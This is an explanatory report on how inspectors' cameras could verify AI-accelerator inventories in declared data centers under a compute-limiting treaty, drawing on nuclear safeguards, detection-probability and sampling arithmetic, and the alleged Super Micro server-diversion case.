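# Video surveillance of AI accelerators in declared data centers

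## What cameras would check in a declared data center

Video surveillance of AI accelerators is a proposed way to verify an international agreement that limits AI computing. Accelerators are chips specialized for AI computation, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) in large AI data centers. Under such an agreement, a state would declare where its accelerators are, and inspectors would install cameras in those buildings to check that nobody secretly removes, adds or swaps accelerators. The method comes from nuclear safeguards, which are checks against states turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. No AI agreement with such cameras exists yet, and nobody appears to have published a field trial of them in an AI data center. What is known about how well they would work therefore comes mostly from nuclear facilities, chip-smuggling cases or arithmetic.

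### The agreement, the host and the inspectorate

One detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would cover any linked set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Every such cluster would have to be in a facility that its state has declared. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each state would submit a register of the chips in these clusters, with their location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. The state would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction.

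The register lists only what the host, meaning the state and the company that own and run the site, chose to enter. A lot of hardware can also move in 90 days. Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, treats the state and the company as one colluding party in the worst case. That seems right for planning, since a government set on cheating could order its companies to help.

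The inspectorate checks the host's declaration and can send people to the site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey, rates physical inspection as deployable today but notes that inspections take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Cameras would monitor the data center between visits.

### Accelerators, trays and racks

Accelerators in an AI data center sit on circuit boards inside trays, flat metal units that slide into a rack like drawers into a cabinet, so a visitor in the aisle can't see them. The rack also holds network switches, power equipment and cooling.

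NVIDIA's newest rack to ship is the Vera Rubin NVL72, which went on sale in volume in the second half of 2026. The product line brought in about $20 billion in its first quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Each rack weighs about 4,000 pounds and holds 72 Rubin GPUs in 18 compute trays, four to a tray, plus nine trays for the switches that connect them. A thief could probably move a tray with its four accelerators on a cart, but would need a truck to take a whole rack.

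Those ratios apply only to this product. Another rack in the same family, the Groq 3 LPX, has 32 trays with eight accelerators of a different type in each. The next design, Kyber, will put 144 GPUs in one rack. NVIDIA shipped its first NVL72 racks in 2024, a revised model in 2025 and Vera Rubin in 2026, so an inspectorate would have to learn new hardware about once a year. To calculate the number of accelerators from the number of trays, it would have to know which product each tray belongs to and that the tray is full.

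The outside of a rack is of limited help in telling whether it holds GPUs. NVIDIA's standard grouping of Vera Rubin equipment has 40 racks, 16 of which hold 72 Rubin GPUs each, for a total of 1,152. The other 24 hold other processors, storage and networking equipment. All the racks follow one mechanical design, and NVIDIA's list of parts shared by its two types of rack includes even the tray handles.

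### Three questions about the hardware

Cameras in a declared data center would help check how many accelerators the site holds, whether anyone has changed the racks since the last check, and whether any hardware has left the building. The use of a camera differs greatly among these three checks.

Video is weak evidence of how many accelerators a data center contains. It can show that a hall has 500 racks with a tray in every slot, but a tray full of accelerators looks the same from the front as an empty one. Deliberate look-alikes are a bigger problem, and a 2026 US indictment alleges that smugglers showed inspectors non-working replica servers. An accurate count requires opening the trays or identifying the chips electronically.

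Cameras are much better at detecting changes to racks, because a viewer can see someone pull out a tray without knowing what is inside it. If the view is fixed and the complete footage shows that nobody disturbed a rack for a month, the rack still holds the same hardware. But technicians also open racks for legitimate reasons. NVIDIA has cut the time to assemble a compute tray from nearly two hours to five minutes, and administrators can replace a switch tray while the rack keeps running. Hardware designed for quick servicing presumably also lets someone remove components quickly.

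Cameras would have to check for accelerators leaving the building separately from changes to racks, because either can happen without the other. A tray can be taken out of its rack, spend a week on a repair bench and go back without leaving the building. Spare accelerators can be taken from a storeroom and out of the building without anyone touching a rack. Doors and loading bays are cheap to monitor because there are few of them, but items often pass through in boxes that hide them from the cameras.

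If the cameras miss a chip leaving a declared data center, the mistake is hard to correct later. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that lost or stolen chips lack notable physical features and are hard to tell from other computers at a distance. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into controlling known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They conclude that the search for hidden chips fails first as violations require less computing. A chip that leaves a declared site unnoticed therefore moves from the easiest category to enforce, known chips, to the hardest, hidden chips. The detection goal set by the parties determines how small a loss the cameras have to catch and how soon.

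### Computation is invisible

Koopmanschap and Barten also compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found tamper-proof cameras in five of them. They list the cameras under "verifying chip activity", along with on-site inspectors and devices that measure what chips do. That label overstates what cameras can verify, because a rack running a model for customers and a rack training a forbidden model look alike on video.

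To check how chips are used, the literature relies mostly on other tools. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for large-scale AI computing, none of which is a camera: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors for quantities such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The draft treaty lists cameras as one of several methods for checking chip use, along with power and network measurements and rerunning declared workloads.

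Cameras can still help in limited ways. One way to stop a data center from joining a large training run is to limit the network links between groups of chips, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that cameras might confirm that nobody has changed those limits. They also propose using cameras to verify that particular servers stay unplugged. Both checks depend on cables, which a camera can see. Verifying that servers stay unplugged would be useful under the draft treaty, which would require owners to power off any AI hardware whose use inspectors cannot verify, and would have inspectors or approved devices confirm continually that it stays off.

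Cameras would also check that power meters and network taps stay connected to the accelerators they are meant to monitor. These devices give information only about the chips attached to them, so their readings mean little if the host has moved the real accelerators elsewhere or rewired the meter. Cankaya's design, which uses network taps to record what chips compute, lists the taps' cabling among the things to watch around the clock.

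### Containment and surveillance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, uses cameras there as part of what it calls containment and surveillance. Containment is any physical barrier or device that restricts movement or access, such as a wall, a cage, a locked container or a seal that shows whether someone has opened it. Surveillance is observation, by a person or an instrument, to detect movement or interference. Each reduces the cost of the other. For example, a room with solid walls and two doors needs cameras only at the doors.

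The IAEA uses over 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals, according to a statement quoted in the draft treaty. That is about 16 seals for every camera. Nuclear operators can leave a good deal of material sealed for long periods, and a sealed container needs little watching. A data center would probably have to rely more on cameras, because working racks need repairs and every repair would break a seal. It would also have no equivalent of the radiation sensors, because an accelerator without power gives off no signal that would reveal its presence.

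Containment and surveillance protect continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that what inspectors once verified has not changed since. Suppose inspectors spend a week in a hall checking 1,000 trays and confirm that the trays hold 4,000 accelerators, which becomes the baseline inventory. The cameras start recording as the inspectors leave. If the footage has no gaps after ninety days, and every opened rack matches a repair that the host reported and the inspectors could check, the inspectorate can carry the figure of 4,000 forward without a recount.

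Cameras can extend an earlier verification but not replace it, so they depend on unbroken footage and a correct initial count. If one camera fails for a weekend, inspectors have to verify every rack in its view again, though not the rest of the hall. A wrong initial count does more damage. If 50 of the 1,000 trays were fakes on the first day, the true count was 3,800 accelerators, and even perfect footage will preserve the error for as long as the cameras run.

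Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, reach a similar ranking for methods of checking whether exported chips have stayed where the buyer said they would be. They rate on-site inspection as highly effective and remote video as medium, and they see video as a possible follow-up to an earlier visit. But they also say governments could introduce video within about a year, and that it is intrusive only during installation.

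Only one of the two precedents cited for fixed cameras fits well. The IAEA's Next-Generation Surveillance System puts cameras in tamper-indicating housings to confirm that nuclear material is still in its place, which is close to the task in a data center. The United Nations Special Commission in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at test stands for missile engines to confirm that no prohibited activity took place there. This precedent fits less well because a prohibited training run, unlike an engine test, can't be seen on video.

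### Whose cameras, and how much to trust them

Scher and Thiergart include cameras in a deliberately low-tech scheme that needs no new chips. States report their data centers, count the accelerators and keep a register up to date. Inspectors visit and confirm that a random sample of the expected chips is there. The scheme adds continuous monitoring if visits seem too rare to catch chips moved between them. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would more likely install their own cameras in the halls than rely on access to the operator's, and should aim them at the chips. Since trays hide the chips, the cameras would have to point at the racks.

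They set a lower bar for the perimeter and exits, where they think the fences and cameras that data centers already have are likely to suffice, provided both sides can monitor them jointly. They cite a nuclear arms treaty's monitoring protocol as precedent, but no test supports this judgment. It also fits poorly with their assumption elsewhere that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification. Such a state would have bought the existing cameras, run the cables and kept the keys to the recording room. Joint monitoring would therefore need some proof that the pictures are live and unaltered, and providing it would bring the inspectorate close to installing its own equipment.

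Cankaya trusts devices less, and considers seals and cameras a helpful layer of defense but full assurance against tampering by a highly capable state unlikely in the near future, "if ever". Cankaya therefore assumes that cameras, sensors or even vetted guards of diverse backgrounds watch over the verification equipment for as long as it is in use. They would continuously monitor the outer perimeter, who enters or leaves, and which devices those people handle inside. Seals would be checked only occasionally, by random sample.

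One of Cankaya's reasons for caution applies directly to cameras. The host can build a replica of the installation and practice against it in private for as long as it likes. However, a state that wants to cheat in secret has to beat every layer of monitoring on every attempt, while the inspectorate needs to catch it only once. This argument is persuasive if the layers are independent, but ten cameras on one recorder are closer to one layer than to ten. A camera is also a device in the host's building, open to the same doubts as the equipment it monitors, which may be why human guards remain on the list.

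*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes a more commercial route. Many chips can already perform attestation, a cryptographic proof of what they are and which software version they run. Aarne would extend this from single chips to a whole data center, and combine it with access controls that outsiders can verify and tamper-evident cameras that third parties could access. Attestation would help identify the chip inside a tray, which a camera cannot do. Operators might want such a system before any treaty exists, because it would let them prove their security to customers and regulators. The obstacles Aarne names are unfinished research and missing standards. Governments cannot write a requirement into an agreement until someone has specified precisely what it means.

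The draft treaty calls for tamper-proof cameras, while Aarne asks for tamper-evident ones, where interference leaves a detectable trace even if nothing prevents it. Tamper evidence is an easier standard to meet, and it may be enough against an opponent who mainly wants to stay undetected.

### What past treaties suggest

Arms control offers some evidence about when inspectors use remote monitoring. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 analysis from Uppsala University by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Institutions that carried out inspections used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of treaty parties that inspected each other.

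This is a correlation in a small set of treaties, from a two-day research sprint, and remote monitoring here covers more than cameras, including the 337 facilities of the network that detects nuclear tests. Institutions also tend to serve treaties with many members, where keeping resident inspectors everywhere would be impractical. The figure therefore shows that institutions have more experience with remote monitoring, but not that cameras work better when an institution runs them.

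Andersson Sundén and colleagues list limits to the analogy with AI. They note that a nerve agent such as sarin has no civilian use, so an inspector only has to check whether it is present, whereas the same GPUs can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. This limit affects cameras less than most other methods, because cameras would check only whether the GPUs are present. They also note that AI changes on cycles of 6 to 24 months, and inspection procedures, including those that use cameras, would have to keep up.

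The difference between inspection by institutions and inspection by the parties themselves matters most if an AI agreement starts with only the United States and China. In the Uppsala data, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of bilateral cases, and there was little remote monitoring when parties did the inspecting. In the best-known example, under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

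## How large a loss must be caught, and how quickly

A detection goal specifies the smallest loss that inspectors must catch, how soon they must catch it, and with what probability. The parties have to agree on this goal before anyone buys cameras, because it determines most of the design. If the goal is to notice a missing rack within a month, a few cameras per hall taking hourly pictures might be enough, and an inspector could review the pictures every few weeks. To notice a single missing tray within a week, the inspectorate would need cameras close enough to show each tray, much more frequent pictures, and people or software to review the pictures every week.

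In nuclear safeguards, catching smaller losses requires more frequent inspections. The IAEA plans its inspections around a loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, while the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) says the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it adopted the lower figure. Since the agency is chronically short of money, any proposal to change the figure becomes a political dispute among its members.

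Governments also differ in how much uncertainty they will accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they did not set either number. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both as political judgments about how much doubt each government should tolerate. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only category that needed intrusive inspection.

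### The nuclear model

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement calls for "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and for deterrence through the risk of early detection, but it doesn't define these terms. In 1977, after several years of work, an advisory group of technical experts proposed figures for the quantity, the detection time, the detection probability and the probability of a false alarm. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), the group called its figures provisional guidelines, and the IAEA accepted them as such.

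The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It allows for material lost in processing, so it is larger than the amount that ends up in the weapon. The IAEA bases its timeliness goals on conversion time, an estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into metal weapon parts. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built the necessary plants, rehearsed with substitute materials and finished the rest of the bomb.

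| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in compounds such as oxides | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

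Physics and engineering can inform the first two parts of the goal, but not the third, which is how likely inspectors should be to notice a theft of plutonium. The IAEA now sets target probabilities in a separate internal plan for each state. Its glossary gives one example, a 50 percent chance of finding gross defects when checking fresh fuel.

Critics have challenged both the quantities and the times. Cochran and the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, argued that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be cut to about one-eighth. They estimated that a skilled state could build a one-kiloton weapon with 1 kilogram of plutonium, and an unskilled state with 3 kilograms.

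Cochran accepts the estimate that metal can be converted into weapon parts in 7 to 10 days. In 1945 Los Alamos took nine days or less to make the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb. Cochran therefore argues that a detection goal of one month is too slow to catch a diversion before the parts are finished. A month is also too short for diplomacy, since the IAEA could not get a report through its board to the UN Security Council in that time. Cochran adds that the IAEA inspects less often than its own goals require, because of limited resources and resistance from member states. The criticism of the one-month goal seems right to me, since a month is longer than the estimated conversion time. An AI agreement could easily repeat the mistake by starting from a convenient reporting period.

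Accelerators are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because they are separate items, like fuel rods. For fuel rods and other items, the IAEA expects the records and the physical count to agree exactly and investigates any difference. By contrast, Cochran estimates that a plant processing 80 tonnes of used fuel a year can't measure its plutonium precisely enough to rule out a loss of half to one significant quantity.

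### An equivalent for accelerators

There is no agreed significant quantity for accelerators. Cankaya leaves other researchers to work out how much secret computing it would take to defeat a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* comes closest to an answer. Its draft agreement limits undeclared clusters to the equivalent of 16 H100s, counting each H100 as 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. A cluster also exceeds the limit if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the total in 16 H100s.

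The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents applies to what owners may keep undeclared, and the draft does not require cameras to catch a loss of that size. The limit is still a sensible starting point for deciding what cameras should catch, because a host that secretly removed more than 16 H100-equivalents could build a cluster that the treaty would forbid. Such a cluster would also be hard to find afterwards. The draft treaty's authors think a hidden data center with 10,000 chips is probably easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. They describe their numbers as best guesses and say the limit might have to fall to 8.

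Sixteen H100-equivalents is a small amount of current hardware. A Vera Rubin compute tray holds four accelerators, each several times faster than an H100. If each matches four H100s, one tray reaches the limit, and if each matches eight, half a tray does. Inspectors who want to catch a loss of this size should therefore plan to detect a single missing tray.

The time allowed for detecting a loss can be worked out much as the IAEA did for plutonium, by asking how long a cheater would need to do something forbidden with the stolen chips. The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, with a lower limit of 10²³ for further training of models that existed before the treaty. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, which means about 73 days to reach 10²³. More chips shorten both times in proportion. The table assumes that one accelerator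 equals four H100s and that the stolen chips work together efficiently.

| H100-equivalents removed | Trays | Time to 10²³ operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 73 days | 2 years |
| 128 | 8 | 9 days | 3 months |
| 288 | 18 (one rack) | 4 days | 41 days |
| 1,152 | 72 (four racks) | 1 day | 10 days |

These times, like the IAEA's conversion times, leave out transport and installation. Even so, updating the register of chips every 90 days, as states would do, may be too infrequent. A host that removed one tray just after an update could finish a forbidden run on an existing model before the next update was due. With four racks, it could finish the larger kind of run in under two weeks, so inspectors who collected footage once a month might not learn of the theft until the training was over.

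The quantity is also less stable than its nuclear counterpart. The IAEA still uses uranium figures it published in 1980, since the physics of a bomb does not change. AI developers, however, keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computing. In an emergency, the draft treaty would let the head of its technical body lower the limit on undeclared clusters immediately, for up to thirty days without further approval. An inspectorate whose installed cameras could distinguish only whole racks could not adjust to a lower limit that quickly.

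### One large removal or many small ones

The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity in one action, from protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up to that quantity. An abrupt diversion of four racks would leave a visible gap in the hall, and almost any camera would record the removal. The difficulty is reviewing the footage in time. In a protracted diversion, a single tray can go out during what looks like a repair. The inspectorate has longer to react, but it needs a closer view and a record of where every removed tray went.

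Slow removal gives inspectors more chances. Suppose they have a probability *p* of catching any one removal. They miss it with probability 1 − *p*. If the removals are independent, they miss all *k* of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.3, inspectors would probably miss any given theft. Over ten thefts, though, they would have about a 97 percent chance of catching at least one, because the chance of missing all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. The host would still have a 49 percent chance of removing two trays unnoticed and a 34 percent chance of removing three.

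By the same formula, inspectors need only about a 21 percent chance of detecting each tray's removal to have a 90 percent chance of catching a host that takes ten trays one at a time. To have the same chance of catching the first tray, they need a 90 percent chance per tray. Allowing a larger loss therefore greatly reduces the detection rate the cameras must achieve, provided that the host makes ten separate trips. A host that takes all ten trays in one trip gives inspectors only one chance to catch it, although that trip is much more conspicuous.

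The bigger problem is that the formula assumes each removal is detected independently. Suppose the 30 percent figure reflects the inspectorate's uncertainty about whether its cameras cover a particular service door, so that they catch either every removal through it or none. A host that uses that door ten times then has a 70 percent chance of completing all ten thefts undetected, compared with 3 percent under the formula.

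Detection also suffers in less extreme cases. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the host has found a complete blind spot, and that otherwise the cameras have a 37.5 percent chance of catching each removal. The average chance of catching a single removal is still 30 percent, but the chance of catching at least one of ten removals drops from 97 to 79 percent. That chance can't exceed 80 percent, however many trays the host takes.

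Shared blind spots are likely because the host chooses the route. After each theft that brings no complaint, the host has more evidence that the route works. More cameras of the same kind, placed by the same plan, would not help much. Unannounced visits, or a second device that fails for different reasons, would make detection somewhat less dependent on the same blind spots. The IAEA normally uses two containment or surveillance measures where nuclear material is difficult to verify again.

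### Deterring a host that has to stay hidden

Even a modest chance of detection can deter a host that fears getting caught. Cankaya takes this argument from *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, a cryptography paper by Aumann and Lindell. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to stay hidden. It is deterred when the probability of detection, multiplied by the harm it would suffer if caught, exceeds its expected gain from cheating. With a 30 percent chance of detection, that harm has to be more than about 3.3 times the expected gain. At 97 percent, it has to be only slightly greater than the gain.

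Cankaya concludes that a covert adversary is far cheaper to defend against than an open attacker, because inspectors can check random samples and add layers of detection until cheating stops being worth the risk.

Deterrence is hard to estimate because nobody can measure what a government would gain by cheating or lose if caught. The IAEA calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", though it expects deterrence to increase as detection improves. Daley raises the possibility that a large enough lead in AI would give a country a lasting and decisive advantage. A government that believed this might accept almost any penalty, or might stop hiding once it was far enough ahead. Against such a government, cameras are useful mainly for the warning they give, so the speed of detection matters more than its probability.

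Deterrence also depends on what happens after an alarm. A camera that goes dark for an hour may have been sabotaged or may have a bad power supply. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. A host that can blame every anomaly on a malfunction has less to fear, but the agreement will soon collapse if the inspectorate treats every malfunction as cheating. If inspectors notice 30 percent of removals but can prove only a quarter of those, the chance of a proven violation is 7.5 percent per removal and 54 percent over ten, even if detections are fully independent.

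False alarms make excuses more believable. If each rack in a 500-rack hall produced one false alarm every 1,000 days, inspectors would get an alarm about every two days. The alarm from a real theft would be one of about 45 in a 90-day period. This is presumably why the IAEA's advisers wanted a figure for false alarms alongside the other three.

After a camera or seal anomaly, IAEA inspectors verify the nuclear material itself, because the agency does not treat the anomaly as proof that any is missing. In a data center, inspectors would open the affected rack and compare its trays with the baseline inventory. A host could attribute a camera failure to faulty wiring, but would find an empty tray harder to explain. The visit has to come quickly, because the host could otherwise borrow hardware from another facility until the inspectors leave, a concealment method the IAEA lists for nuclear material.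 Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for common false alarms and agree on investigation steps that reliably end in a finding of error or malice. Daley would have them agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it.

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) warn against building verification around the worst case. They note that the more dangerous a technology is, the harder governments find it to set worst-case scenarios aside, as with American fears of a Soviet first strike. For accelerators, worst-case planning would mean assuming that the host has a hidden building ready, a perfect blind spot and no fear of exposure. The cameras would then have to catch the loss of a single chip immediately and with certainty, which no camera system could do.

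The covert-adversary argument partly addresses this warning because it accepts imperfect detection. But Cankaya still assumes a host with the best cyberattack capabilities in the world. Although that assumption is reasonable for testing whether someone can hack a camera, it is a poor basis for choosing the detection goal, which requires the parties to decide which losses they can tolerate.

The parties could compromise by setting different detection probabilities for losses of different sizes. For example, they could require a 30 percent chance of detecting the loss of any single tray within 73 days, and at least a 90 percent chance of detecting the loss of eight trays within nine days of the last removal. If the host took the eight trays separately and the removals were independent, meeting the first standard would already give a 94 percent chance of detecting at least one removal, though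 not necessarily in time to meet the second.

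## Making the first count when accelerators look alike

Any error in the first count persists once cameras take over, so a host has a strong incentive to cheat before recording starts. It would also have time to prepare, because the draft treaty on superintelligence gives states 120 days to submit their registers.

The counting procedure has to come from nuclear inspections, where inspectors compare the operator's list with what is in the plant and then test a random sample of the listed items.

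### From the declaration to the first recording

Take a site that declares 1,400 Vera Rubin racks, which hold 25,200 compute trays and 100,800 accelerators.

Inspectors would first compare the declaration with the building's floor plan, then walk through the building to check the plan. They would look for omissions, such as a storeroom of spare trays missing from the register, a second loading bay, or thick power cables running to a room that the plan shows as an office. Sampling can't find any of these, because a sample drawn from the host's list contains only what the host put there. The manufacturer's sales records give a partial check on the list. If they show 26,000 trays delivered to a site that declares 25,200, the host has to account for the other 800.

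Next, inspectors count racks and occupied slots without opening anything. At two minutes a rack, ten pairs of inspectors could cover the whole site in about five hours. The count shows only that the slots are full. It also gives each tray an address, such as hall 3, rack 112, slot 7, which inspectors need to draw a random sample.

Inspectors should draw the sample themselves, on site, and reveal it one rack at a time. A host that saw the sample the day before could move real trays into the chosen slots overnight. Even without seeing it, the host could move real trays from racks that inspectors have finished to racks they have not reached. Sealing the finished racks would make this harder, as would a ban on moving any tray during the count without an inspector present.

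Inspectors record each tray's address, its printed serial number and whatever its accelerators report electronically about themselves. When they open a tray, they also record how many accelerators it holds and whether those work. These records make up the baseline inventory.

The cameras have to be watching each tray as soon as inspectors finish checking it, since one unwatched night is long enough to swap trays. Sampling a large site can take weeks, so the first trays checked need watching long before the count ends. The simplest solution is to install and test the cameras before the count and keep them recording throughout.

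### How many trays to open

Suppose the host has hidden *d* false trays among *N*, and inspectors open *n* trays at random. The chance that they miss one particular fake is (*N* − *n*)/*N*. If they miss it, the chance that they also miss a second one is (*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1), and so on to the last fake. Multiplying these *d* fractions gives the exact chance of missing every fake. The fractions are nearly equal, so one can replace each of them with the middle one and get

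(1 − *n* / (*N* − (*d* − 1)/2))^*d*

For 95 percent confidence of finding at least one fake, this chance has to equal 0.05. Solving for *n* gives

*n* ≈ (1 − 0.05^(1/*d*)) × (*N* − (*d* − 1)/2)

The IAEA also plans its samples with an approximation. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* checked the agency's formula against an exact calculation. In every case relevant to safeguards, the formula gave the same number of items or up to three more, so the approximation is harmless.

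The table applies the formula to the site with 25,200 trays, again assuming that one accelerator equals four H100s. The last column also assumes that ten two-person teams work eight hours a day, and that each team takes half an hour to shut down a tray, slide it out, open it, test it and put it back. Nobody has published a measured time for this job.

| False trays | H100-equivalents missing | Trays to open | Share of the site | Working days |
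|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4,000 | about 300 | 1% | 2 |
| 25 | 400 | about 2,850 | 11% | 18 |
| 4 | 64 | about 13,300 | 53% | 83 |
| 1 | 16 | 23,940 | 95% | 150 |

Sampling works well against large frauds. To find one of 250 fakes, inspectors need to open only about one tray in 84. In a smaller hall with 1,000 trays, 50 of them fake, opening 57 would be enough.

Sampling saves inspectors almost no work when the fraud is small. A single tray may reach the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and inspectors have to open nearly all the trays to be 95 percent sure of finding one false one. If they open 300 trays and find nothing wrong, they can conclude only that the site probably has fewer than 250 fakes. With 249 fakes, the host could have close to 4,000 H100-equivalents somewhere else, almost 250 times the limit.

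Inspectors could do less work by settling for a 30 percent chance of finding a single false tray and a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of eight. Opening 30 percent of the trays, or 7,560, would meet both standards. That would still take ten teams about 47 working days, with technicians shutting down trays throughout. At a new site, inspectors could spread the work out by testing trays as they arrive, before installation.

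The formula also assumes that inspectors recognize every fake they open. If they recognize only half, they need to open roughly twice as many trays, about 600 instead of 300 in the easiest case. A glance under the lid would probably not be enough to identify a fake, since the circuit board can be a replica too.

A theft is easier to detect when the host spreads it over more trays. The host could take 1,000 accelerators by removing all four from each of 250 trays, or one from each of 1,000 trays. In the second case, inspectors need to open only about 74 trays to have the same 95 percent chance of detecting it, provided they test every accelerator in each. A careful host would therefore empty as few trays as possible. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* models a nuclear operator in the same way, and examines what happens when items that the plan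 treats as identical hold different amounts of material. In a data center with several products, the host would start with the trays that hold the most computing power, so inspectors should sample each product separately or calculate *d* from the most powerful tray on the site.

### The Super Micro case

A US criminal case is the best available evidence of what happens when auditors count AI hardware by appearance and label. It involves Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds AI servers, though the company is not a defendant. On March 19, 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against three people: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom the prosecutors call a "fixer".

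In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that a company in Southeast Asia, identified only as Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their final user. Prosecutors say the servers mostly traveled through Taiwan to Company-1, where a shipping firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China without the export license US law required. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

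Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious and, as Company-1's orders grew, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Chang allegedly helped control the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying.

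The U.S. Attorney's Office alleges that the defendants staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working physical replicas, for auditors to find where Company-1 was supposed to be storing its purchases. The office published photographs of replicas from an audit in August 2025. Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI* reports an allegation that Sun supplied photos and videos of the staged servers to an auditor who was elsewhere, being entertained at Company-1's expense. That auditor may never have seen the replicas in person.

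In December 2025 the US Department of Commerce came to check the servers itself. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly took some of the same replicas out of their boxes, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked the replicas in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing it, and prosecutors published stills.

How many real servers went missing is less clear. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the headquarters version of the announcement, quotes an FBI official referring to "hundreds of servers". The $2.5 billion involved suggests more, since at about $250,000 for eight H100s it would buy around 10,000 eight-GPU servers. That number also fits better with thousands of replicas.

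Most of this account is still only alleged. Liaw and Sun both pleaded not guilty on April 1 (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro cofounder, consultant plead not guilty in US AI chip diversion case*). On October 8, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, which include conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The same article attributes the December staging, and Sun's alleged false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection, to the indictment rather than the plea. Sun has therefore admitted taking part in the conspiracies, but his plea does not confirm every detail about the stickers and hair dryers.

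Liaw still denies the charges. Chang had not appeared in court by October, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Super Micro said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. Sun pleaded guilty under a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced on September 8, 2027. Any terms of cooperation remain undisclosed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

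If the allegations are true, replicas with the right labels passed at least one professional audit. The defendants reused some of the August replicas in December, which they are unlikely to have done if the first audit had exposed them. The prosecutors call the December staging an "attempt" to pass the inspection, so it doesn't prove that government inspectors were fooled too. If one auditor in August relied on pictures from the people under audit, that audit's result also didn't depend only on how convincing the replicas looked. Inspectors of a declared data center should take their own pictures and choose which boxes to open.

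Cameras recorded the relabeling, and prosecutors could use the footage as evidence. Their announcement did not say whose cameras these were or when investigators first saw the footage. The real servers were allegedly already in China when the relabeling was filmed. The case therefore supports using cameras to collect evidence of fraud, but does not show that they can prevent a loss. It also shows why an inspectorate would want cameras in storerooms and packing areas as well as over the racks.

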